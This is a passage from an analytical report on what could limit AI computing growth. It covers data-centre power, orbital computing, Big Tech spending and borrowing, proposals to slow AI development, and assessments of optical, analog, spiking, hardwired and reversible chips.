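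Forecasts differ on how much on-site power companies can install. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts from on-site gas by 2030. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis article by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), suggests that on-site generation could exceed 40 gigawatts as early as 2028 and power more than half of the data centres built each year. By September, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). Binding orders are better evidence than announcements, but they don't show that plants are running. When the IEA checked US on-site gas projects by satellite, only about a fifth had started clearing land or building.

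Companies could also use the grid capacity that utilities build for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year and don't need the rest of the time. Long and Lee (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, estimate that US grids could supply 76 to 126 gigawatts more to customers willing to pause for a few hours whenever supply is tight. The lower figure would require data centres to give up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown. Operators can pause training runs, but they would need batteries or generators to keep customer services running. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

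Power will very probably delay many data centers, and in some regions it may be the main obstacle. Through 2027, it seems less likely than memory to limit the world's total computing capacity, because companies have several expensive ways to get more electricity quickly but almost no way to get more memory quickly.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid altogether by putting AI chips in orbit, where the sun can shine on solar panels almost all the time. Heat is the usual objection, since a satellite has no air or water to carry it away and can only radiate it. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates up to

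5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts per square metre.

A panel at 60°C that radiates from both sides can shed about 1,250 watts per square metre, after a 10% allowance for an imperfect surface. One gigawatt would then need 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, compared with about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. Cooling is therefore a serious engineering task, but no harder than supplying the power.

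Launch cost is a bigger obstacle. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, roughly the figure for SpaceX's Starlink satellites, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching them at $3,000 a kilogram would cost $60 billion, more than an entire gigawatt data centre on the ground. At $200 a kilogram it would cost $4 billion, about as much as six or seven years of electricity for that data centre. Google's researchers suggested in 2025 that launch prices might fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, and Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

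Even if launches were free, putting data centers in orbit would save only the cost of electricity and land, which is small next to the cost of the chips. The chips would also be hard to repair. Orbit would be attractive mainly if companies could no longer get building permission or electricity on the ground, and it is unlikely to add much computing capacity before the 2030s.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

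Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle buy a large share of the world's AI chips. For years they paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted growth curves to their accounts from the second quarter of 2023 onwards. Operating cash flow was growing 23% a year and capital spending 70%. If those trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

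The five companies' capital spending overtook their operating cash flow on schedule or slightly early, for the first time in data going back to 2011. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and took in $542.9 billion from operations, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter.

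The companies differ widely. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the third-quarter spending figures below, which include leased equipment. Free cash flow, in billions of dollars, is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
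| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

None of the four is short of money. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), and Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year. A $5.2 billion fine also accounted for part of Alphabet's deficit. But the five companies have already cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, so they can save little more there.

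Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend considerably more in 2027, while Meta has put off giving a forecast. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year. If the five companies' cash flow and spending both followed Epoch AI's trends from their 2026 pace, spending would exceed cash flow by about $370 billion in 2027 and over $1 trillion in 2028. But the credit-rating agency S&P expects cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The recovery would require revenue to catch up or spending to slow.

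### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If the companies filled a $1 trillion gap entirely with bonds, the amount would be more than a quarter of that market at its present size.

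Some of the borrowing doesn't appear as the companies' own debt. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. In such deals a separate company usually borrows the money, and lenders rely on the tenant's promise to pay rent. The Bank puts the total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the large cloud companies at more than $4 trillion.

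The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip designer invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy its chips. Each company's accounts look healthier than they would if outsiders had supplied the money, and one failure can hurt several companies. The Bank did not predict a crash. When companies in the Nasdaq index lost over $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, the Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited.

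Epoch AI argued in August, based on a study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The five cloud companies' accounts support this for 2026. If lenders and shareholders had provided no new money, the companies could still have paid their dividends without drawing on their savings by cutting capital spending by 9%. But financing matters more each year that spending grows faster than cash flow, and on the trends above, the cut would have to be about a third in 2027.

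### How a downturn would reach chip orders

If AI developers' revenue grew more slowly than planned, they would have trouble raising money and might try to renegotiate their computing contracts. Cloud companies borrow and build partly on the strength of those contracts, so their lenders would ask for higher interest and their shareholders would press them to spend less. The easiest thing to cut is equipment they have not yet ordered, mostly servers full of AI chips. A rise in interest rates or a loss of confidence among lenders would have the same effect even if AI revenue kept growing.

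Orders can fall while the use of AI is still rising. Companies buy new chips mainly to expand, so orders depend on how fast demand is growing. Imagine a cloud company with 100,000 chips that triples its stock in a year to keep up with its customers:

1. It buys 200,000 chips and ends the year with 300,000.
2. If demand triples again, it has to buy another 600,000.
3. If demand instead grows by a third, it needs only 100,000, half as many as the year before.

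Economists call this the accelerator effect, and it explains why spending can fall much faster than any technical trend. If chip price-performance stopped improving, spending growth alone would still make each year's added capacity about 1.7 times the previous year's. If spending fell by half while price-performance kept rising 49% a year, companies would add 25% less capacity than the year before.

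Long contracts would soften such a fall for a while, but a customer that runs out of money can't honour its contract. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital spending in 2026, and Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of services.

Contracts and building sites indicate fairly well how much capacity companies will add in 2027 and, less reliably, in 2028. They provide almost no evidence about the 2030s. Forecasts of spending go wrong much sooner. In January 2026 Wall Street analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending that year, and by July they expected $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

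US spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4% of the country's economic output in early 2026. If that spending grew 70% a year while the economy grew 5%, it would reach about 16% of output in five years, nearly the share that all private investment makes up today. Spending growth will almost certainly slow well before then, unless AI makes the whole economy grow far faster. The investment data don't show whether the slowdown will be gradual or sudden.

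### Local opposition and proposals to slow AI

Governments and voters could also choose to slow the build-up. Local opponents of data centres object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale power prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. But a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew tended to have lower retail prices, because more customers shared the cost of the grid. The complaint about pollution is better supported in some places. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide rose sharply in neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre after the company installed gas turbines.

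Some American counties have responded with temporary bans on new data centres, and states have passed stricter rules. In *Boom or bust?*, American Experiment, a conservative think tank in Minnesota, blames the state's new rules on power and water for Amazon's decision to drop several projects there. It argues that a grid should supply anyone who wants to buy power, with the choice of industries left to the market. Supporters of restrictions reply that residents bear the costs of a data centre while most of the profits go elsewhere.

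A local ban mostly moves construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with strict limits. Epoch AI's list now includes a site with about 280,000 H100e at Nusajaya, across the strait in Malaysia, and another on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Bans would have to spread much more widely to limit construction worldwide. Public opinion might allow wider bans, at least in the United States. *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites polls in which 70 to 90% of Americans are sceptical of AI, and asks why they would accept power plants nearby for a technology they expect to take their jobs.

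National proposals target AI development itself. Fitzgerald's forecast of a trillion dollars applies only if nobody seriously "paces" the AI market, and several people had already proposed doing so by then. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed outside testing of advanced models and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Congress has not passed, would go further and pause advanced AI development.

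Supporters want time to test powerful systems and make sure people can control them. Opponents fear losing ground to China or handing power to the largest companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain.

These proposals would affect hardware differently. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay some research, but companies would still need nearly as many chips to serve customers. Research used about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, so a complete halt to development could idle up to half of its chips until customers' use grew to fill them. New orders would probably fall sooner and further, because lenders are counting on revenue from models that developers haven't built yet.

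## Tests of chips that compute with light, analog memory or spikes

A chip that did the same work with a tenth of the electricity, or without scarce memory, would ease several of these shortages at once. Companies and universities have built many candidates, and some report gains of a hundred or a thousand times. These figures are hard to compare, so it helps to ask the same questions about each prototype:

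- What did it run? Recognising handwritten digits takes a few thousand weights (the numbers that a neural network multiplies its inputs by), while a leading language model has hundreds of billions.
- How accurate were the results? Analog hardware saves energy partly by accepting errors.
- Does the energy figure include memory, control circuits and conversion between analog and digital signals?
- Which chip is it up against, and how busy was that chip? A GPU that serves one user at a time looks very inefficient.
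- Could existing factories make it in large numbers?

Even the comparison chip's rating can mislead. Papers on new kinds of chip often rate Nvidia's H100 or H200 at 5.65 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, but half of those are operations the chip skips because a number is zero. Without them, the figure is 2.8 trillion.

Energy outside the arithmetic matters because of Amdahl's law, which applies to new kinds of chip as it does to extra cores. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, point out that it limits savings in energy as well as time. If a fraction x of a system's energy goes on multiplication, and a new chip multiplies k times as efficiently, the whole system becomes more efficient by a factor of

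1 ÷ (1 − x + x/k).

If multiplication uses 40% of a system's energy, a chip that multiplies ten times as efficiently makes the whole system about 1.6 times as efficient. A chip that used no energy to multiply would make it only about 1.7 times as efficient. A tenfold gain is possible only if the new chip takes over work that accounts for at least 90% of the energy use. Designers can sometimes get closer to that share by changing the algorithm so that more of the work suits the chip.

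### Wafer-sized processors

The alternatives closest to the market are still digital. Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor out of nearly a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dies. Its WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM next to its 900,000 cores, so it can read a model's weights without using separate memory chips. Willison (2024), a software developer, tried the company's public demonstration in August 2024 and received a reply at 1,833 tokens a second, many times faster than people can read.

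The wafer's gain in energy efficiency is much smaller than its gain in speed. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an H100 and a WSE-3 as baselines for a model with 120 billion parameters. Its figures imply that the wafer generated tokens 65 times as fast as the H100 but produced only 3.7 times as many per joule. The H100 generated 45 tokens a second, which suggests that it was serving very few users, so the wafer's advantage in a busy data centre is probably smaller.

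Memory is the main weakness of this design. At 4 bits per parameter, a 120-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes, more than one wafer holds. Newer process nodes won't help much because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking.

Cerebras now combines its wafers with GPUs. A model can read all the words of a prompt together, which keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, which depends on fast memory. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that using GPUs to read prompts and wafers to write answers yields five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same writing speed. This is the company's own figure. Cerebras plans 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Nvidia has announced a multiyear collaboration with it, so wafer-sized chips have already reached volume production. They are likely to take a growing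 share of the work where users will pay for quick answers.

### Chips built for a single model

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, goes further and builds a model's weights into the chip's wiring. Its first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. The table shows how fast different chips generate text for one user when running that model. The Cerebras and Groq figures come from kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor for Taalas, and the H200 figure is calculated from Taalas's claim that HC1 is 73 times as fast.

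| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 |
| Groq, which also keeps weights in SRAM | about 600 |
| Cerebras | about 2,000 |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 |

Taalas also says that HC1 uses a tenth of the H200's power, which would make it 730 times as efficient per token. But a GPU produces far more tokens when it serves many users. The Rubin system that MLCommons tested had about 60 times as much capacity under heavy load as under light load. If an H200 gained as much on this model and HC1 gained nothing, HC1 would still be about 12 times as efficient.

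The test favoured HC1 in other ways. It used prompts and answers of about a thousand tokens, while software agents can use hundreds of thousands. A long conversation also needs more memory, because its data can't be wired into the chip beforehand. Taalas stored the model's weights in 3 and 6 bits to fit them on the chip. Bajic, who runs the company, concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this made the answers worse. The second version of the chip uses standard 4-bit numbers.

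Fixed weights save space because a circuit that always multiplies by the same number can be simpler. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a design study, puts the saving at nearly fivefold for each unit that multiplies and adds. Liu and colleagues found a larger one for 4-bit weights, which can take only 16 different values. Their wiring sends all the inputs that share a weight a to the same place, where the chip adds them up before it multiplies:

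ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃ + … = a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …).

In the model they chose, each artificial neuron has 2,880 inputs, so 16 multiplications replace 2,880.

Chips with a model's weights built into their wiring have to be remade for each new model. Liu and colleagues estimated that a straightforward design for their 120-billion-parameter model would need over 200 sets of photomasks, costing more than $6 billion. They reduced the cost to $184 million by putting the weights only in the upper layers of wiring, so that the design's 16 chips could share most of their masks. Each later update of the weights would cost $44 million. Taalas takes the same approach, changing two of more than 100 layers, and says it needs two months to turn a new model into a chip.

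For a large AI company, $44 million is small next to the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt data centre. Obsolescence is a bigger problem. A company might use a GPU for five years with a succession of models, but a hardwired chip is scrap once customers want a better model. If that happens after one year, the chip has to produce its tokens at a fifth of a GPU's hardware cost to break even. Taalas claims its chip costs a twentieth as much, though only for a small model. Liu and colleagues calculated that their design would be 5,555 times as fast as an H100, but with yearly updates it would produce only 8.6 times as much per dollar over three years.

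The chips will also have to hold much larger models. HC2, the second version, is meant to hold about 20 billion parameters per chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). A model with 450 billion parameters would then need at least 23 chips, each wired differently.

AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to use Taalas's hardwired chips alongside GPUs. Liu and colleagues expect such chips to become more attractive as companies settle on a few dominant models, but so far developers have kept replacing their models. By the early 2030s, hardwired chips could plausibly cut the cost of routine work severalfold for models that stay in service for a year or more. They can't train models or test new designs, work that took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

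### How light multiplies

Optical computers do their multiplication with beams of light. The classic building block is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer. It mixes two beams, sends them along separate paths, delays one slightly, usually by heating its path, and mixes them again. Depending on the delay, the waves reinforce or cancel each other at each exit. If the beams enter with amplitudes a and b, then apart from fixed shifts in timing they leave with amplitudes

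a cos θ − b sin θ and a sin θ + b cos θ,

where the delay sets θ. The device has multiplied a pair of numbers by a two-by-two matrix.

A mesh of interferometers does the same for a longer list of numbers. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, followed by a stretching or shrinking of each number, followed by another rotation, so the computer can multiply by it in four steps:

1. Converters turn the digital inputs into voltages, and modulators use these to set the strength of each light beam.
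2. The beams pass through one mesh, then a row of devices that weaken each beam by a set amount, then a second mesh.
3. Detectors turn the outgoing light into electrical currents.
4. More converters turn the currents back into digital numbers.

For a 64 × 64 matrix, each mesh needs 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 interferometers, and the whole circuit has 4,096 adjustable parts, one for each number in the matrix. Light crosses the circuit in well under a billionth of a second, and the circuit performs all the multiplications as the light passes through.

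Many newer chips use a simpler method. A beam's brightness represents the input, and the fraction of the light that a modulator lets through represents the weight. The brightness of the light that emerges represents their product, and one detector adds up the products by collecting several beams.

The optical part uses little energy, but the converters use a lot. An n × n array does n² multiplications for about 2n conversions, so it has to be large before the energy saved on multiplications exceeds the energy spent on conversions. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) included the electronics when they rated their own optical processor. It has nine inputs and three outputs and does 54 billion operations a second on a projected 2.5 watts, or 0.022 trillion operations per joule. At the same energy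 per input and output, an array would need about 1,200 of each to match the H200's official rating. The largest arrays in the processors described here have 128.

Noise also caused an average error of 19% in each multiplication, which fell to 11% when each one was repeated four times and the results averaged. In the slower mode the processor recognised 98% of handwritten digits but only 72% of a sample of small colour photographs. Because random error falls with the square root of the number of repeats, each additional bit of precision takes four times as many repeats and four times the energy. The trend in AI towards 4-bit numbers therefore helps analog computing, although it helps digital chips as well.

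Besides multiplication, neural networks need a step such as replacing every negative number with zero. Optical circuits are bad at this because light beams barely affect each other. In *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, Zhou and Dong (2026) explain that most systems therefore convert the signals to digital form and back between layers, which can cancel the gain from fast multiplication. They hope for networks that compute entirely with light but find no existing material that meets all the requirements. Heated interferometers also draw power when idle.

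### The optical processors of 2025

Three companies published results in *Nature* in 2025 that went well beyond earlier prototypes. Lightmatter's processor is the most relevant to AI. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it ran established networks, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT, with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips on many tasks. The processor has four optical arrays, each of which handles a 128 × 128 matrix.

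Two techniques made this accuracy possible. The processor gives each block of numbers its own scale factor, so that small numbers aren't lost to rounding when other blocks contain much larger ones. It also amplifies the analog result before converting it to digital form, which lets a low-precision converter detect small differences, and then divides the converted result by the same factor. Lightmatter also had to stabilise each of about a million optical components against changes in temperature.

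Lightmatter's processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.82 trillion per joule. Lightmatter counts these as 16-bit operations, and an H100 does 1.4 trillion of those per joule. Physics World reports that the design could grow to a 512 × 512 array on a single die. If efficiency rose in proportion to the array's width, the larger chip would do 3.3 trillion operations per joule. That is more than the Rubin chip's roughly 2 trillion at 16 bits but less than its 7.6 to 9.7 trillion at 8 bits, and 8 bits is enough precision for many AI programs.

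Lightelligence built its processor, PACE, to respond quickly. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) report in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* that it can finish a multiplication in 3 nanoseconds. They tested it on Ising problems, where the goal is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting two-way switches. The program repeatedly multiplies by the same matrix, and a short delay is valuable because each round has to wait for the last. Random noise even helps, because it lets the search escape poor solutions. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that PACE was about a hundred times as fast as commercial GPUs at this task.

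That result is little evidence of how well the chip would run language models, which use many different matrices. PACE, with a 64 × 64 array and a 1-gigahertz clock, does at most 8 trillion operations a second, while an H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion. Aifer and colleagues also warn that small machines for Ising problems often lose their advantage on larger problems, because moving data on and off the chip takes too long.

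Microsoft's machine avoids most of the conversions between analog and digital. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which light does the multiplication and analog circuits do the remaining steps. The signal travels around the loop about once every 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts it to digital form only after it stops changing. Errors in one pass tend to shrink in the next.

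Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version of their light-based computer would do 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, compared with 4.5 trillion for current GPUs. The machine they built has 16 light sources and 256 weights, or 4,096 if it works through them in turns, and does about 26 billion operations a second. It classified pictures of digits and clothes and solved small problems in medical imaging and finance. Nobody has built the projected machine, which would have 100 million weights, 390,000 times the 256 in the existing one, and run 40 times as fast.

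Digital chips will improve in the meantime. If their efficiency rises 34% a year, they would get from Rubin's level to 500 trillion in about 14 years, which is still below the estimated ceiling of 1,200 trillion for 8-bit CMOS. Microsoft's approach would therefore be a big advance if it worked at full size within about five years, but a much smaller one in the late 2030s. It also needs networks that settle into a stable state, which few AI companies use today.

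Liu, Hua and colleagues at Lightelligence believe that optical processors are moving from the laboratory into industry and will be far faster and more efficient than electronic ones. But no processor described here has yet run a large AI model using less energy than a current GPU. New manufacturing technologies also take about five years to reach high volume, so optical processors are unlikely to supply a noticeable share of AI computing by the early 2030s. They may still find buyers for tasks that need an answer within nanoseconds.

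### Optical links between chips

Light is already useful for moving data. An optical link turns bits into pulses of light, sends them through a fibre or a channel on a chip, and turns them back into electrical signals. The receiver only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, so the noise that spoils optical arithmetic does little harm. Light also loses very little strength over the length of a data centre, whereas electrical signals in copper weaken quickly at high data rates.

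Data centres have long used optical fibre between racks, and suppliers are now bringing the optics right up to the processor. Lightmatter has made this its main business. In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter's founder presents the optical processor as research for the future and says today's problem is connecting millions of chips. He also accepts the argument from Amdahl's law, since moving data takes at least as much time and energy as computing, even in AI.

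Faster links could make a real difference by the early 2030s. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, connecting every chip at the speed now used inside a server raised the largest efficient training run 20-fold. Faster links won't raise the number of operations a chip can do, but they can greatly reduce the time it spends waiting.

### Analog memory

Analog memory chips multiply where they store the weights, which removes the need to fetch them. The usual design is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance G. When the chip applies a voltage V to a row, Ohm's law says that a current of G × V flows through the cell. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents from all the cells in a column add up in the wire below, so column j carries

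Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + G₃ⱼV₃ + …

For example, applying 0.1 volts to a 5-microsiemens cell and 0.2 volts to a 3-microsiemens cell in the same column produces a current of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 microamperes. The whole grid multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers in a single step. Conductance can't be negative, so chips usually store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells.

Analog memory cells store values imprecisely. In phase-change memory, a short pulse of heat switches a piece of material between an ordered state that conducts well and a disordered one that doesn't, and states in between can represent many values. But two cells that receive the same pulse end up slightly different, and every reading is a little noisy. The disordered material also keeps settling for months, so conductance falls roughly as a power of time. With a typical exponent of 0.05, it drops by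 11% every time the cell's age increases tenfold. A chip can correct for the average drift by rescaling its outputs, but not for differences between cells. Developers therefore add noise when they train a network, so that small errors in its weights affect its output less.

In their 2026 survey of the field, Katti and colleagues still list HERMES, a phase-change chip from 2023, as IBM's latest of this type. It does 9.8 trillion operations per joule in its faster mode and 2.5 trillion in its more precise one. The H100 and Rubin cover about the same range at 8 bits, but IBM made HERMES on a 14-nanometre process, several generations older than theirs. The digital parts of the chip would use less energy on a newer process, so the approach may be able to do more operations per joule than these figures suggest.

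Capacity is the bigger problem. HERMES holds about 4.2 million weights in 64 cores, each with a 256 × 256 grid. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 1,900 such chips, while Taalas fits the model on one of its own chips. Language models also multiply by numbers that change with every conversation, and HERMES's analog memory is badly suited to storing these because it is slow to rewrite and wears out.

Katti and colleagues think AI will need new devices like these because CMOS has little room left to improve, although Rubin already uses less energy per 4-bit operation than the minimum they give. Chen and colleagues hope that analog computing in memory, among other technologies, will make AI a thousand times as efficient by 2035. Nobody has yet shown such a chip running a large language model at a competitive speed and cost, so a thousandfold gain from these chips by then is very unlikely. Small models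 in cameras, hearing aids and similar devices are a more realistic market for the early 2030s.

### Spiking chips

Spiking or neuromorphic chips imitate the way the brain communicates. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total v, which leaks away slowly and rises when signals arrive:

new v = λ × old v + the sum of the weights of the inputs that just fired,

with λ slightly below 1. When v passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief signal, or spike, to the neurons it connects to and resets its total. Neurons that receive nothing do almost no work, so the chip's energy use depends on how much is happening.

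The brain shows why this could save energy. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that its grey matter uses about 3 watts, including 1.67 for communication and only 0.05 for computation. Sending fewer signals therefore saves far more energy than faster arithmetic would.

On paper, the best spiking chips do well against GPUs:

| Chip | Type | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | digital, 8-bit | 2.8 |
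| Rubin | digital, 8-bit | 7.6 to 9.7 |
| SpiNNaker2 | spiking and conventional | 6.4 |
| Loihi 2 | spiking | 15 |

These ratings favor the spiking chips, because the power figures for GPUs include large external memories. SpiNNaker2, sold by SpiNNcloud Systems, combines ordinary processor cores with circuits for multiplication. Loihi 2 is an Intel research chip. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in Hala Point, a microwave-sized machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It can do up to 20 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on at most 2.6 kilowatts. A single Nvidia Rubin GPU package now nearly matches the whole machine, doing 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on about 2 kilowatts.

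Results on language models are still modest. In 2025 a team that included Intel researchers adapted a model to Loihi 2 that had 370 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of leading models. In preliminary tests, it ran up to three times as fast as a conventional language model on a small GPU for portable devices and used half the energy. Spiking networks are also hard to train, and developers usually train them on GPUs first.

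In a data centre, spiking chips lose much of their advantage because a GPU can read a network's weights once for many users. Suppose that 5% of the network's neurons fire for each token. A spiking chip then reads about 5% of the weights per token. A GPU reads all of them, but if it serves 64 users at once, it spreads each reading over 64 tokens, which is equivalent to reading about 1.6% of the weights per token. The spiking chip reads less only if the GPU has fewer than 20 users. It still does less arithmetic, but reading weights often takes more time or energy than the arithmetic does.

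A robot or sensor has only one user, and its surroundings often stay the same for long periods, so Katti and colleagues see these devices as the natural market for spiking chips. They don't expect the chips to work beside GPUs in data centres soon. The survey also cites much more hopeful researchers, who proposed in 2025 to imitate language models with spikes and look-up tables, using a ten-thousandth of the usual computing resources. That claim hasn't been tested on a large model, so it is a poor basis for forecasting AI computing in the early 2030s.

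Simulating brains is a different case, because these chips were designed for networks of spiking neurons. Hala Point holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so simulating one would take about 800 to 8,000 such machines, drawing 2 to 20 megawatts. A large data centre could supply that much power today. But the machines would simulate only simple spiking neurons, and the links between machines would have to carry signals fast enough to keep up with a living brain.

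## Tests of reversible, superconducting, probabilistic and quantum computers

When Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency ceiling for silicon, they assumed that a chip throws away the energy of every signal it switches. Reversible circuits recover and reuse part of that energy. Superconducting circuits replace the transistor with a switch that needs far less energy, and probabilistic chips save energy by letting their switches behave randomly. Quantum computers may use more energy per step than any of these, but they need far fewer steps for certain problems.

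### Logic that runs backwards

Landauer's minimum applies only to information that a computer erases, and engineers can build any circuit from gates that erase nothing. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits a, b and c, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as "a AND b". Applying the gate a second time restores the original three bits.

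Circuits like this produce a lot of leftover bits, and clearing them would cost the energy that the gates had saved. Charles Bennett of IBM published a way round this in 1973:

1. The computer runs the program and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the program backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks.

The computer takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory, but it never has to erase its intermediate results.

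Avoiding erasure isn't enough, because real chips lose most of their energy in charging wires and transistor gates. Each of these acts as a capacitor with capacitance C. A conventional chip connects it suddenly to the full supply voltage V and loses ½CV² in the resistance R of the path, however small R is. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time T, much longer than RC, the current is only CV/T and the loss is

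(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV².

With T = 20RC, this loss is a tenth of the conventional one. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply and can be reused in the next cycle. Engineers call this technique adiabatic switching.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains why adiabatic circuits also need reversible logic. A circuit can drain a wire gradually only if some other signal still records whether the wire holds charge. If the circuit has erased that record, it has to dump the charge all at once and loses the full CV² of energy, which Thornton puts at about a million times Landauer's minimum. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips approach that minimum.

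Halving the energy loss in an adiabatic circuit requires switching about half as fast, and beyond some point slower switching increases the loss because the transistors leak for longer. Most designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and need a power supply that ramps up and down in two, four or eight staggered phases. They also charge every node on every cycle, while a conventional chip uses switching energy only at nodes that change. If a tenth of the nodes in a conventional chip switch on each cycle, an adiabatic version with the same voltage and capacitance has to recover at least 90% of its energy to match the conventional chip's energy use.

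Slow reversible chips are also poor value at present prices. An H100 costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years. A reversible chip that used no power but ran at half the speed would therefore save a tenth of a chip's price, but matching the H100's speed would require buying a second one. Such a chip would make more sense at a site that couldn't get more power, or if its lower heat let engineers stack many layers of logic cheaply.

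### Vaire's test chip

The best test so far is Ice River, a chip from the London company Vaire Computing. It has reversible logic and its own resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth to raise and lower the voltage. Vaire's Michael Frank calls it the first chip to combine the two. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

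Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the conventional circuit used 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River on a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 times as much on an adder. Ice River therefore saved 44% and 29%. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. In May 2025, Vaire had said that early tests of its components showed it could halve the electricity that many computations need (Kahn, 2025). The chip, made on a 22-nanometre process, ran at 500 megahertz, about a quarter of an H100's clock speed.

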